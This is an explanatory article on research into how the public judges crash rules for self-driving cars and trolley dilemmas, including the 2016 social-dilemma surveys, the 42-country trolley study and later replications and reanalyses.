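# The Social Dilemma of Self-Driving Cars, the 42-Country Trolley Study and "The Car That Knew Too Much"

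## Before 2016: trolley problems, self-driving cars and the research team

Since 2015 the psychologists Jean-François Bonnefon and Azim Shariff, the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan and a changing group of colleagues have asked the public what a machine should do when it cannot avoid harming someone. Their best-known example is a self-driving car that must either kill its passenger or run into people on the road. The work began with *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), in which Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan surveyed Americans about cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more people. In 2020 a team led by Edmond Awad compared how people in 42 countries judge the trolley problem, a much older puzzle about a runaway tram. Bonnefon told the story behind the research in *The Car That Knew Too Much* (2021), a book for general readers.

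### The tram driver and the surgeon

A sacrificial dilemma is a choice in which someone can kill one person to save several others. The most famous one started as a side illustration in an essay on abortion, *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, by the British philosopher Philippa Foot (1967). Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only choose between two narrow tracks. Five workmen are on one track and one is on the other, and the tram will kill anyone on the track it takes. Foot took it as obvious that the driver should steer towards the one man.

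Foot was puzzled that most people judge the tram case differently from another case in which one death would save five people. A mob will kill five hostages unless a judge produces the culprit for some crime. The judge does not know who did it but could frame an innocent man and have him executed, which most people find appalling. The doctrine of double effect, which Catholic writers used in the abortion debate, explains the difference by intention. The judge needs the innocent man to die in order to save the hostages. The tram driver foresees the one man's death but does not aim at it, and would not jump off and kill him with a crowbar if he survived by clinging to the tunnel wall.

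Foot came to prefer an explanation based on people's negative duty not to injure others and their positive duty to help them, which is usually weaker. The tram driver will injure somebody on either track, so he should do the least injury he can. The judge would be injuring one man to help five, so comparing the number of people on each side doesn't settle whether he should.

In *The Trolley Problem*, the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985) retold the story with a trolley and replaced the judge with a surgeon. The surgeon has five dying patients and could save them all by cutting up one healthy young man, who has come in for a check-up and refuses to volunteer. Everybody Thomson asked said that the driver may turn the trolley but the surgeon may not operate.

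Thomson then changed the case so that the driver has fainted and a passer-by standing at the switch can send the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one workman instead of five. A driver who does nothing drives the trolley into five people, whereas a passer-by who does nothing only lets them die. Thomson summed up Foot's view of the surgeon as the claim that killing one is worse than letting five die. If that is right, the passer-by must leave the switch alone. Thomson thought the passer-by may throw it, and concluded that Foot's explanation could not be right as it stood. In 2008, however, Thomson argued that turning the trolley onto the one person is wrong after all, as Shaver recounts in *Thomson's Trolley Switch* (2011).

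Most people who speak of the trolley problem now mean the version with a passer-by at the switch. Psychologists use the name for a family of dilemmas in which a runaway rail vehicle will kill five people unless someone acts, including some in which one person's body stops the trolley.

The utilitarian answer to such a case is the one with the best total outcome. When only the number of people is known, that means the fewest deaths, so a utilitarian diverts the trolley. The same reasoning would permit the surgeon to operate, which is why opponents of utilitarianism often cite the surgeon case. In their papers, Bonnefon and colleagues use "utilitarian" only to mean the course that minimises casualties, without any theory of happiness or well-being.

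### From reflex to program

For decades the trolley problem was a way to test moral principles, but self-driving cars seemed to turn it into an engineering question. In 2007 robot cars completed the first benchmark test in realistic city conditions, and by 2015 Google's car had covered thousands of miles on real roads. Optimists forecast that self-driving cars would eliminate up to 90% of traffic accidents, but software would be controlling the cars in the accidents that remained.

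In CNRS News' *The Ethics and Morals of Self-driving Cars* (2017), Bonnefon argued that self-driving cars are unusual because they give a machine a decision that people have never made by reasoning. Human drivers in a crash act on reflex, but a programmer has to decide in advance, with plenty of time to think, what the car will do. Passengers also have no time to intervene during a crash, whereas a doctor has time to accept or reject a computer's recommendation.

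Bonnefon and colleagues had already given two further reasons for settling the rules early. With millions of self-driving cars on the road, even very unlikely events will happen to some of them. And the software must contain some rule for these situations even if they never arise. The second reason is weaker than it seems, because an engineer can write a rule such as "brake hard and stay in lane" without weighing one life against ten.

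It has always been hard to know how often real crashes involve a choice of victims. In *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues noted that drivers who die cannot report whether they faced a dilemma, and that drivers who survive may not have noticed one. They held that society should agree on the rules beforehand, however rare such cases are.

The 2016 paper illustrated the problem with three drawings. One shows a car that will run down several pedestrians unless it swerves into a single passer-by. This is close to Foot's tram, where the vehicle will kill somebody either way and the driver's duty is to do the least injury. In the other two drawings, the car must kill its passenger to spare the people on the road, one pedestrian in one drawing and several in the other. Foot's driver and Thomson's passer-by are in no danger whichever way they choose, but someone who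 buys a self-driving car and rides in it may be the person it kills.

A utilitarian self-driving car is programmed to minimise deaths, even if that means killing its own passenger, while a self-protective one protects its passengers whatever the harm to others. Bonnefon and colleagues expected manufacturers and regulators to have trouble choosing between the two, because they need rules that are consistent, do not cause public outrage and do not put off buyers. Someone who wants the car to swerve into one passer-by to save several people should, to be consistent, also want it to kill its one passenger to save several people, but customers may not buy a car that would do this.

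### Why the self-protective car is tempting

Bonnefon and colleagues described the clash between the two cars as a social dilemma, a standard idea in psychology and economics. *Social dilemmas* (Dawes, 1980) defined it by two conditions: each person gets more from the selfish choice, whatever everybody else does, but all are better off if everyone cooperates than if everyone is selfish. Pollution is one of Dawes's examples.

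An invented example shows how self-driving cars can fit this definition. Everyone in a town sometimes rides in a self-driving car and sometimes walks. A crash involves one passenger and ten pedestrians, and the car can save either the passenger or all ten pedestrians. One resident is among these eleven people and is equally likely to be any of them, so she has a 1/11 chance of being the passenger in her own car and a 10/11 chance of being a pedestrian in front of someone else's.

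If every car in town is utilitarian, the passenger dies and the pedestrians live, so her chance of dying is 1/11, or about 9%. If every car is self-protective, the ten pedestrians die and her chance is 10/11, or about 91%. She would much rather live in the first town. But she chooses only her own car, and that gives four combinations:

| Her chance of dying in the crash | Other cars are utilitarian | Other cars are self-protective |
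|---|---|---|
| **Her car is utilitarian** | 1/11 | 1 |
| **Her car is self-protective** | 0 | 10/11 |

If she has a self-protective car and everyone else has a utilitarian one, she is safe in both roles, because her own car saves her when she rides and the others save her when she walks. If the types are reversed, she is certain to die, because her own car sacrifices her when she rides and the others run her down when she walks.

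The self-protective car lowers her risk by 1/11 in both columns, from 1/11 to 0 if the others have utilitarian cars and from 1 to 10/11 if they do not. So she should buy it whatever her neighbours do, and they should buy it too, because they face the same table. Everyone in the town then has a risk of 10/11, when it could have been 1/11.

Her choice of car makes a difference only when she is the passenger, which is one case in eleven. In that case a self-protective car saves her and kills ten other people. Her expected gain is 1/11 of a life, and the expected loss to everyone else is 10/11.

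The result depends on the number of pedestrians. With one instead of ten, a resident's risk is 1/2 whether all the cars are utilitarian or all are self-protective, so the town gains nothing by cooperating. The result also depends on everyone sometimes walking. A resident who always rides is perfectly safe in a self-protective car and has no selfish reason to care what other people drive. Real towns contain some people who sometimes walk and some who always ride, so their interests would be less aligned than in the table.

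The fractions also describe the risks within a crash, not the risk of having one, as Bonnefon stressed in the essay for CNRS News. Self-driving cars might have as little as a tenth of the accident risk of cars with human drivers, but a buyer who dwells on what the car would do in a dilemma can easily forget how rarely one would come up. Fear of being sacrificed could then keep that buyer in a more dangerous ordinary car.

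These calculations assume a self-interested resident. The 2015 surveys tested whether actual people approve of the utilitarian car but want the self-protective one for themselves.

### The researchers and the order of their work

Bonnefon is a cognitive psychologist at the Toulouse School of Economics and a senior research director at the CNRS, France's national research organisation. Shariff is a social psychologist who also studies how morality relates to religion and economics. He was at the University of Oregon when the first paper came out and has since moved to the University of British Columbia. Rahwan was then at the Media Lab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and is now a director of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin. His research, called "science fiction science" on the website *Human × Machine*, tries to anticipate how artificial intelligence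 will change the way people live.

Awad has degrees in informatics, computing and engineering, and a master's in media arts and sciences from MIT, according to the University of Oxford's page *Dr Edmond Awad*. He led the design and development of the Moral Machine, the team's website of imagined car crashes, in 2016, according to his profile at the Uehiro Oxford Institute, an ethics centre. He was a postdoctoral researcher at the Media Lab from 2017 to 2019 and is now a senior lecturer in economics at the University of Exeter.

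Foot and Thomson argued about which choice is right, whereas Bonnefon and colleagues measure which choices people will accept, an approach they call experimental ethics. Bonnefon wrote in 2017 that the Moral Machine was meant to inform authorities and carmakers about what the public finds acceptable before the cars arrive in large numbers, not to determine what is moral. Awad and colleagues argued that even if ethicists agreed on a solution, their work would be useless if citizens disliked it and refused the cars.

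The team ran its first six surveys between June and November 2015. It posted a preprint of *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* on 12 October 2015, before the surveys were finished, under the earlier title *Autonomous Vehicles Need Experimental Ethics*. *Science* published the final version on 24 June 2016. The Moral Machine, which grew out of that paper, opened the same month.

Visitors to the Moral Machine website see 13 crashes per session. In each one, a self-driving car must kill one group of characters or another, and the visitor chooses the outcome they prefer. The crashes vary in nine factors, including the number of characters, their age and whether pedestrians are crossing legally. Awad and colleagues collected about 40 million decisions from more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories, and published the results in *Nature* in October 2018. The strongest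 preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Participants chose to visit the site, so they were not a representative sample of any country's population.

In 2020 Awad, Shariff, Rahwan, Bonnefon and their colleague Sohan Dsouza went back from cars to the trolley itself. The project page *Moral Machine* lists the resulting paper, which reports the moral decisions of 70,000 participants in 42 countries and appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). MIT Press brought out Bonnefon's book in October 2021, with the subtitle *Can a Machine Be Moral?*

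## 2016: people approve of cars that sacrifice passengers but would not buy one

The six surveys in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* had 1,928 participants, all US residents. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan recruited them on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them 25 cents each. Psychologists often use the site, although its workers are not necessarily representative of Americans. Every survey ended with an easy question about the scene, such as how many pedestrians were on the road, and the researchers excluded anyone who got it wrong, typically about one in ten.

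### The six surveys

In the first survey, 182 people considered a car that must kill either its one passenger or ten pedestrians, and 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice the passenger. On a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), their median rating for the most moral way to program such cars was 85. Only 67% expected real cars to be programmed to minimise casualties. Respondents expected cars to be less utilitarian than they thought cars should be, whereas science fiction often portrays machines as too ready to sacrifice people for the greater good.

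The second survey (451 people) varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100. Only 23% approved of killing the passenger to save a single pedestrian. Approval rose with the number of pedestrians, and people already strongly preferred sacrificing the passenger when it would save five.

In the third study, 259 people imagined riding in the car alone, with a co-worker or with a family member. Having a relative aboard made the sacrifice seem less moral, but the average rating stayed above the midpoint of the scale, with a 95% confidence interval of 54 to 66. Participants then rated how likely they would be to buy each kind of car. With a family member aboard, the median was 19 out of 100 for the utilitarian car and 50 for the self-protective one.

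The fourth survey gives the best evidence that self-interest causes the gap. Its 267 participants divided 100 points among several crash algorithms three times, based on how moral each one was, how comfortable they were with other people's cars having it, and how likely they were to buy it. An algorithm that kills the passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for other people's cars, but only 33 for purchase. An algorithm that swerves into one pedestrian to save ten people scored well on all three. So participants had no general objection to buying a car that kills one person to save ten, but they were less keen when that person would be the buyer.

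The last two surveys were about regulation. In the fifth, 376 people read about a human driver or an algorithm that could sacrifice the person in the car to save one or ten pedestrians. They thought the sacrifice was about equally moral whether a human or an algorithm made it, with a median rating of 70. They were more willing to have the law require it of algorithms than of human drivers, but average support was below the midpoint in every version. Support was highest for an algorithm that saves ten people, with a confidence interval of 33 to 46.

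In the sixth study, 393 people imagined riding in a self-driving car alone, with a relative or with their own child. They said whether the government should require such cars to minimise casualties, and how likely they would be to consider buying one with and without that rule. The median likelihood of buying was 59 for an unregulated car and 21 for a regulated one.

The opposition to regulation is odd if people are simply selfish. In the invented town of riders and walkers, a law making every car utilitarian would make everyone safer, so even a selfish resident should vote for it. Governments often solve social dilemmas by compulsion, and Bonnefon and colleagues mentioned compulsory vaccination for schoolchildren, which some parents also resist. Perhaps the respondents disliked a government deciding who dies, or pictured themselves only as passengers.

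### Could a utilitarian mandate cost lives?

Bonnefon and colleagues concluded from the sixth survey that a law requiring utilitarian cars may lead to more deaths than it prevents if it puts buyers off, because people will keep driving themselves.

An invented example shows how a small drop in adoption could outweigh the lives saved by a mandated crash rule. Suppose human drivers in some country kill 1,000 people a year, and self-driving cars are 90% safer. If 60% of drivers switch, the other 40% still cause 400 deaths and the self-driving cars cause 60, for a total of 460. The government then imposes a crash rule that every self-driving car must follow, and some buyers change their minds. Even if the rule ends all deaths caused by self-driving cars, human drivers alone will kill more than 460 people if adoption falls below 54%.

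A real crash rule would not work that well, because it would make a difference only when the car had a choice of victims. If the mandate prevented a tenth of the deaths caused by self-driving cars, it would do net harm once adoption fell below about 59.3%.

In the same example, 540 more people die in a year without any self-driving cars than in a year at 60% adoption. If a mandate caused one such year of delay and then saved six lives a year (a tenth of 60), it would take 90 years to make up for those deaths.

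The example assumes that everyone who rejects a self-driving car drives an ordinary one just as far. More importantly, it depends on how much adoption would fall, and we can't estimate that fall from the sixth survey. The figures 59 and 21 are medians on a scale of how likely people said they were to buy, not shares of people who would buy. A median of 21 means that half the respondents put their likelihood at 21 or lower, which is compatible with many different levels of sales. The same people rated both the regulated and the unregulated car, which may have encouraged them to exaggerate the contrast. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that the gap reflected opinion at the very start of a public debate and was "not guaranteed to persist".

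*Ethical dilemmas are really important to potential adopters of autonomous vehicles* (Gill, 2021) surveyed 1,006 Americans and 672 students, who rated the choice between passenger and pedestrian as more important than any of the technical or legal problems listed. This suggests that buyers would think about crash rules, which supports the worry about a mandate. However, listing the dilemma in a questionnaire also brings it to mind.

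### Passenger or pedestrian

The 2016 surveys that asked about buying had participants imagine themselves in the car. In a 2017 commentary on *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Martin, Kusev and four co-authors objected that car buyers are also pedestrians. They argued that respondents who imagine the crash only from inside the car may forget that other people's passenger-protecting cars endanger them when they are on foot. They also wanted researchers to ask which cars participants would like other people to buy, although the fourth survey had asked something close to that.

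Martin, Kusev and van Schaik later ran three experiments with 300 people each, reported in *Autonomous Vehicles*. Half the participants read a scenario much like the original, with one passenger and ten pedestrians. The other half read that they "could be the sole passenger" or could be one of the ten pedestrians. In the first two experiments, some participants read about themselves and others about a stranger. All participants judged how moral a utilitarian car and a self-protective car were, then divided £50,000 between them. The table shows how much more they gave to the utilitarian car, on average.

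| Experiment and person in the scenario | Passenger only | Passenger or pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| First, the participant | −£10,040 | +£30,027 |
| First, a stranger called Sam | +£10,640 | +£32,813 |
| Second, the participant | −£5,973 | +£28,360 |
| Second, an unnamed stranger | +£11,307 | +£30,813 |

Participants in the first experiment who imagined being only the passenger gave the utilitarian car about £20,000 of the £50,000, while those who imagined they could be either the passenger or a pedestrian gave it about £40,000. Their moral judgments shifted the same way, so the gap between approving of the car and buying it disappeared.

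The third experiment asked people to rate their willingness to buy and to ride in the cars, instead of using money as the measure. Willingness to ride is more relevant to robotaxis, since passengers don't own them. The results were similar. People who saw only the passenger's side preferred to buy and ride in the self-protective car, while people who saw both sides preferred the utilitarian one, even when a family member was with them.

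This effect is large, but the experiments can't show whether it comes from concern for others or from self-interest. The longer scenario doesn't state the odds of being a passenger or a pedestrian. Martin and colleagues describe them as even, in which case a participant's own risk is 1/2 whichever rule the car follows, and only concern for the other people favours the utilitarian car. But a participant who assumes they are equally likely to be any of the eleven people, ten of whom are pedestrians, also has a selfish reason to choose the utilitarian car.

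The longer scenario also changes the decision, because it describes a single car whose programming determines the participant's fate in either role. In a real market, as in the invented town, a buyer chooses only her own car and is tempted by the self-protective one. The scenario removes this temptation, so the decision is closer to choosing a rule for all cars. The result is therefore weaker evidence against the social dilemma than it seems, and more relevant to the mandate. People who remember that they are also pedestrians might object less to a law that binds everyone. Martin and colleagues did not ask about a law, but they recommended that carmakers explain both sides in their advertising.

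Other researchers have found that a person's role affects moral judgments as well as purchases. In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021) randomly assigned people in Germany to the role of passenger, pedestrian or observer and asked what the car should do. In their first experiment, with 325 participants, those assigned to be passengers were the least willing to sacrifice the passenger, whether one, two, five or ten pedestrians were on the road. Across the experiments, though, most people in every role favoured saving several lives over their own. Using an indirect questioning technique, the researchers found no sign that participants were only trying to look good.

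Even when the choice is between one passenger and one pedestrian, people's answers depend on how researchers present it. Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019), in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, showed Americans pictures adapted from the Moral Machine, with one passenger, one pedestrian and a countdown. Only 32% of those in the passenger's role chose to kill the pedestrian, so about two thirds chose their own death. In the 2016 survey, only 23% had approved of sacrificing a passenger for one pedestrian. The two figures are unlikely to measure the same settled opinion. The pictures included a crosswalk, which may have suggested that the pedestrian had the right of way.

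### Surveys in Britain, Japan and China

Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022), in *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, surveyed 186 people in the UK and 346 in Japan. They offered three main crash rules: save the most lives, save the occupants or save the pedestrians. In the UK, 55% thought all cars should save the most lives and 46% would choose that rule for their own car. In Japan, the most popular rule was to save the pedestrians, with 55% choosing it for all cars and 57% for their own. People's answers for all cars still differed from their answers for their own, but much less than in the American surveys.

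Those answers changed a lot when Takaguchi and colleagues asked participants to imagine a young relative. When the relative would often ride in the car, 57% of participants in the UK and 40% in Japan wanted it to save the occupants. When the relative would often be a pedestrian, 50% in the UK and 74% in Japan wanted it to save the pedestrians.

They also measured willingness to buy under a mandated setting. Before hearing any of the rules, 74% of the UK participants and 82% of the Japanese participants said they were likely to buy a self-driving car. The UK figure fell to 47% if every car had to save its occupants, and the Japanese figure fell to 60% if every car had to save pedestrians. Both drops are far larger than the one-tenth loss of buyers that a mandate could withstand in the invented example. They would be alarming as drops in sales, but participants were only reporting their intentions.

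But the UK participants were just as reluctant to buy a car under a rule that protects occupants as under one that saves the most lives, with average ratings of 4.13 and 4.14 on a seven-point scale. The order of the questions may also explain part of the fall. Participants gave their first answer before reading about cars that deliberately kill passengers or pedestrians, and reading about this may put people off whether or not the rule is compulsory.

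Takaguchi and colleagues recommend letting each owner choose the rule, at least at first, because they expect this to produce the highest adoption. They inferred this from the other answers and did not ask people how likely they were to buy a car with a choice of settings. Free choice would also bring back the social dilemma that a mandate is supposed to solve. In the invented example, free choice could still be the better option, because adoption saves far more lives than the crash rule does.

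Another Japanese study came closer to the American result. Morita and Managi (2020), in *Autonomous vehicles*, found a gap between what consumers thought moral and what they expected to buy. The amount consumers were willing to pay was also too low for self-driving cars to win a meaningful share of the market.

Results from China are mixed. In *Selfish or Utilitarian Automated Vehicles* (Liu and Liu, 2021), the 580 participants were more willing to use and pay extra for self-protective cars than utilitarian ones. However, they rated the two kinds as about equally right, so they did not prefer to use a car they considered less moral. They had little intention of adopting either, and Liu and Liu concluded that this reluctance was a more pressing problem than rare dilemmas.

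*Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas* (Sui, 2023) asked 460 people which cars they would design and which they would buy. For the utilitarian car, 56% would design it and 44% would buy it. Only 42% would buy the self-protective car. The most popular was a hybrid, which 77% would buy. It always protects its owner over pedestrians, but saves the larger group when only pedestrians are in danger. When its owner is in danger, the hybrid acts exactly like the self-protective car, so its greater appeal must come from the extra rule for pedestrians, the gentler description, or being presented last.

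Nobody seems to have published an exact repeat of the 2016 surveys. The closest is the passenger-only condition in the experiments by Martin and colleagues, where participants thought the utilitarian car somewhat more moral but still spent less on it for themselves. The 2016 team does not seem to have answered Martin and colleagues' criticism in print. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, responded to critics of the Moral Machine, a separate study.

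Other researchers can reproduce the gap, but it does not look like a fixed preference for self-protective cars. People tend to protect whoever the question makes them think of, whether that is themselves, a child in the back seat or a child on the pavement. Answers to the one-sided 2016 questions might still be a fair guide to sales, since someone choosing a family car is probably thinking about the people who will sit in it, but only data on actual purchases could confirm this.

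### May a car favour its user?

It may be wrong to sell cars that put their buyers first, even if most buyers want them. In *Navigating the social dilemma of autonomous systems*, Bodenschatz (2025) reviews the arguments for three policies: sacrificing the user to save several others, protecting the user, and choosing at random. In abstract thought experiments, at least one moral argument supports each policy, so Bodenschatz then asks which features of real self-driving cars would strengthen or weaken each case.

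Respect for autonomy is one reason to let users put themselves first. Takaguchi and colleagues argue that a person's own choice matters especially when that person's life is at stake. But according to Mayer and colleagues, a German government ethics commission held that a car must not sacrifice people who did not create the risk, such as pedestrians, to save passengers who did.

Choosing at random is meant as a compromise. A buyer who refuses a car that would certainly kill her in such a crash might accept one that gives her a chance of surviving. In the invented town, if every car tossed a fair coin, each resident's risk of dying in a crash would be 1/2, compared with 1/11 if all the cars were utilitarian and 10/11 if all were self-protective. A crash would kill 5.5 people on average, compared with one if the cars were utilitarian and ten if they were self-protective.

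There is little sign that the public wants cars to choose at random. Takaguchi and colleagues offered random choice as a fourth option, and very few people took it. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, found that people like rules that ignore the victims' personal characteristics, but prefer to apply them through inaction rather than random choice. Their dilemmas were between two individuals, such as a child and an elderly person, not between a passenger and a crowd. If a car were heading towards ten pedestrians, inaction would mean staying in lane and killing all ten, as a self-protective car would.

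## 2020: trolley problems in 42 countries

In the team's next big study of sacrifice, *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) analysed how 70,000 people answered three classic trolley problems. Nobody in these problems buys or rides in a car, so the self-interest that shaped the 2016 answers is absent. Rahwan's institute, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, explained in a press release that the team returned to the trolley because philosophers and psychologists understand it much better than they do car crashes.

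### Switch, Loop and Footbridge

In all three problems, an empty boxcar (a railway goods wagon) is rolling out of control towards five people. In Switch, which is Thomson's passer-by problem, a man in blue can divert it onto a side track, where it will hit one person. In Loop, the side track curves back towards the five, so the boxcar would still kill them if hitting the one person did not stop it. In Footbridge, the man in blue is next to a large person on a bridge over the track. He can push that person off, and the body will slow the boxcar enough to save the five. He is too light to do this by jumping himself.

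The problems differ in two ways. The first is whether the one person's death is a means of saving the five or a side effect, which is the distinction behind the doctrine of double effect. If the one person got out of the way, the five would still live in Switch but would die in Footbridge and Loop, where the man in blue needs the body to stop the boxcar. Even so, many people find it hard to say whether he intends the death in Loop or only foresees it. The second difference is personal force, because he uses his own strength against the victim only in Footbridge.

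| Problem | The one death is | Personal force | Average choosing sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | a side effect | no | 81% |
| Loop | a means, though people disagree | no | 72% |
| Footbridge | a means | yes | 51% |

The answers came from a "Classic" mode that the team added to the Moral Machine website in June 2017. Visitors saw the three problems in random order. Each problem had a text in one of ten languages and the question "What should the man in blue do?" above two pictures of the possible outcomes. The paper covers answers given up to March 2019, and includes only people who answered all three problems, from countries with at least 200 such people.

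### The same order in every country

The percentages in the table are averages of the country results. The levels varied by country, but in all 42, people chose sacrifice most often in Switch, less often in Loop and least often in Footbridge.

Psychologists already had good evidence that people everywhere prefer Switch to Footbridge, because that gap is large enough to show up in small samples. The gap between Switch and Loop was less certain. Many Labs 2, a project in which Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated well-known psychology experiments around the world, had data on all three problems from 19 countries. People clearly preferred Switch to Loop in 11 of them. In the other eight, the difference could have been chance. It was reversed in two of those eight, but their samples were tiny.

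The larger samples also let Awad and colleagues test whether the gaps were the same size in every country. With only 200 respondents in a country, chance can easily move the gap between Switch and Loop by several percentage points. If the true gap is the same everywhere, results should vary widely among countries with few respondents and cluster around one value among countries with many. The Switch–Loop gap followed this pattern. The gap between Loop and Footbridge was about twice as large, and it varied more among the countries with large samples, where chance matters least. Awad and colleagues concluded that culture strongly influences how people respond to Footbridge.

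The study reports a Switch–Loop gap of about 0.10 in Cohen's h, a standard measure of the difference between two percentages. The usual formula gives 0.21 for averages of 81% and 72%. The reported figure may be lower because the calculation left out the formula's factor of two, which would give 0.107, or because the countries with the most respondents had smaller gaps than the average country. The gap is small by either figure.

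The car crashes in the 2016 paper are closest to Switch. When a car swerves to avoid a crowd, nobody pushes anyone or uses a person's body to stop the car, so none of the crashes closely matches the problem on which countries differ most. But participants in the 2020 study were judging a man, and they might judge a machine differently.

Awad and colleagues argued that an order found in every country probably comes from basic cognitive processes, not cultural norms. The sample weakens this argument. About 20,000 participants filled in an optional questionnaire, of whom 75% were men, 75% were younger than 32 and 73% were college-educated. More than a third were all three. They also leaned left and were not very religious. Young graduates from different countries who enjoy moral puzzles online may be more alike than the general populations of those countries, so some of what looks universal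 could be specific to that group.

This skew probably doesn't seriously affect the order of the three problems. The same people answered all three, so the skew could create a false order only if other people ranked the problems differently. Ahlenius and Tännsjö (2012) had already surveyed random samples of about 1,000 people each in the United States, China and Russia, and in all three countries more people endorsed the sacrifice in Switch than in Loop. The percentages are less trustworthy. About half of participants would push the large person, which is high compared with older studies. Awad and colleagues noted that this matches other recent data on people born after 1990, but that the makeup of their sample could also explain it.

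The claim that basic cognitive processes explain the shared order is harder to defend, because the percentages would look the same if every society taught people that attacking a bystander is worse than redirecting a danger.

Two years later, *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (2022), by Bago, Kovacs and colleagues, tested the two features more directly in 45 countries. It was a registered report, meaning the journal reviewed the plan before the researchers collected data. The researchers repeated experiments by the psychologist Joshua Greene and colleagues that vary intention and personal force. The three problems on the website cannot fully separate the two features, because none combines personal force with a death that is only a side effect.

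Personal force made sacrifice less acceptable in all three groups of countries (Western, Eastern and Southern), which fits the drop in acceptance from Loop to Footbridge. Greene and colleagues had also found that personal force matters more when the death is a means of saving the others. Bago and colleagues confirmed this interaction in Western countries, but in the Eastern and Southern groups the evidence was inconclusive and depended on which participants they excluded.

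### Relational mobility

The share of participants who chose sacrifice varied far more between countries than the order of the scenarios did. In Switch, 82% chose sacrifice in Germany and 58% in China, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. In Footbridge, 49% did in Germany, 32% in China and 66% in Vietnam. Earlier studies had often compared the United States with China or Japan and concluded that East and West differ. Awad and colleagues found that the United States is among the Western countries most willing to sacrifice, while China and Japan are among the least willing Eastern countries, so these comparisons may have exaggerated the difference.

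To explain the variation, the researchers looked at relational mobility, which is how easily people in a society can form new relationships and leave old ones. The scores came from *Relational mobility predicts social behaviors in 39 countries* (2018), for which Thomson, Yuki and colleagues recruited people through Facebook. *Relational Mobility Predicts Faster Spread of COVID* (Salvador and colleagues, 2020) describes the scale as 12 items on which people rate how open others around them are to new friendships and how free those others are to leave bad ones.

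The hypothesis is based on experiments in which people who approved of sacrifice seemed less trustworthy and were less likely to be chosen as partners. People who approve of sacrifice can therefore lose friends. Where relational mobility is high, they can make new friends who share their views. Where it is low, people keep the same circle for life and have few ways to make new friends, so losing one is much worse. They may hide their approval of sacrifice, or come to find the idea unthinkable. If this is right, fewer people should choose sacrifice in countries with lower relational mobility.

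Awad and colleagues acknowledged that the opposite was also plausible. People who can easily change partners must compete to be chosen, which could make them more careful to look trustworthy. The experiments on trustworthiness had also all taken place in Western societies with high mobility, so nobody had shown that people in low-mobility societies lose friends by approving of sacrifice.

The data favoured the first prediction. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, relational mobility's correlation with choosing sacrifice was 0.67 in Switch, 0.56 in Loop and 0.64 in Footbridge. The relationship held when the researchers controlled for individualism, religiosity and gross domestic product. They also explored four other national traits, including the rule of law and how loosely a culture enforces its norms.

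Many of the 42 countries had no relational mobility score, and the reported statistics imply that only 23 entered the analysis of these correlations, a small number for separating the effect of relational mobility from those of three other traits. Most of the relationship came from Asia, where the correlations were 0.95 for Switch, 0.83 for Loop and 0.93 for Footbridge, apparently based on just six countries. The 95% confidence interval for Loop in Asia ran from 0.05 to 0.98, which is compatible with almost no relationship or a nearly perfect one. The countries outside Asia were all fairly high in both relational mobility and willingness to sacrifice, so they provide little evidence of what happens when mobility is low.

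The skewed sample is a bigger worry when comparing countries than it was for the order. If the website attracted an unusual minority in one country and a more ordinary group in another, a difference between visitors could be mistaken for a difference between cultures. The relational mobility scores also describe different people from those who answered the trolley problems.

Some of the variation within Asia, including Vietnam's high figure for Footbridge, could also come from the languages the website offered. It had Chinese, Japanese and Korean versions but none in Vietnamese, Turkish or Hebrew, so many visitors from Vietnam, Turkey and Israel presumably answered in a foreign language. Andrade (2021) found that Arabic speakers give more utilitarian answers to the trolley problem when they think about it in English.

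Rahwan said in the press release that it was too early to draw a clear causal link between a culture's moral choices and how easily its people form new relationships.

### Reanalyses of the relational mobility result

Within months, Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2020) reanalysed the public dataset with a different statistical model and included countries with fewer than 200 participants. Relational mobility no longer predicted sacrifice in Switch or Loop, but it predicted sacrifice in Footbridge more strongly than in the original analysis.

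In *Reply to Claessens et al* (2020), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues accepted that this might be more accurate. They reviewed the experiments behind their hypothesis and found that approving of sacrifice had made a bad impression only in those that used Footbridge or a similar dilemma, such as smothering a crying baby to keep enemy soldiers from finding a hidden group. Two studies that used only Switch had found no bad impression. If people lose friends only for approving of the push, relational mobility should affect only answers to Footbridge. But the participants in those two studies were North American, and people in Asia may see Switch differently.

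The revised result arguably fits the hypothesis better than the original did, but the researchers narrowed the hypothesis after seeing the numbers, so confirming it would require new data. The narrower hypothesis also doesn't explain the differences in Switch, including the 24-point gap between Germany and China. Awad and colleagues conceded this and wondered whether anyone had yet measured the cultural trait responsible. They described the two analyses as distant points among the many that researchers could reasonably have run, in effect acknowledging that two of the three correlations depend on the choice of model.

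Comparisons between countries are also difficult because neighbouring countries often share a language, a religion and much of their history, so they are not independent tests of a theory. If the same older culture gave several neighbours both stable social circles and a reluctance to sacrifice people, the two traits would go together across those countries even if neither affected the other. Six Asian countries account for most of the result, so even a little shared history could affect it substantially.

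In *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023) reanalysed twelve published correlations between national traits, controlling for how close the countries were to one another. Half of the correlations were then compatible with no relationship. In simulations, the methods researchers usually use to account for non-independence still produced too many false positives.

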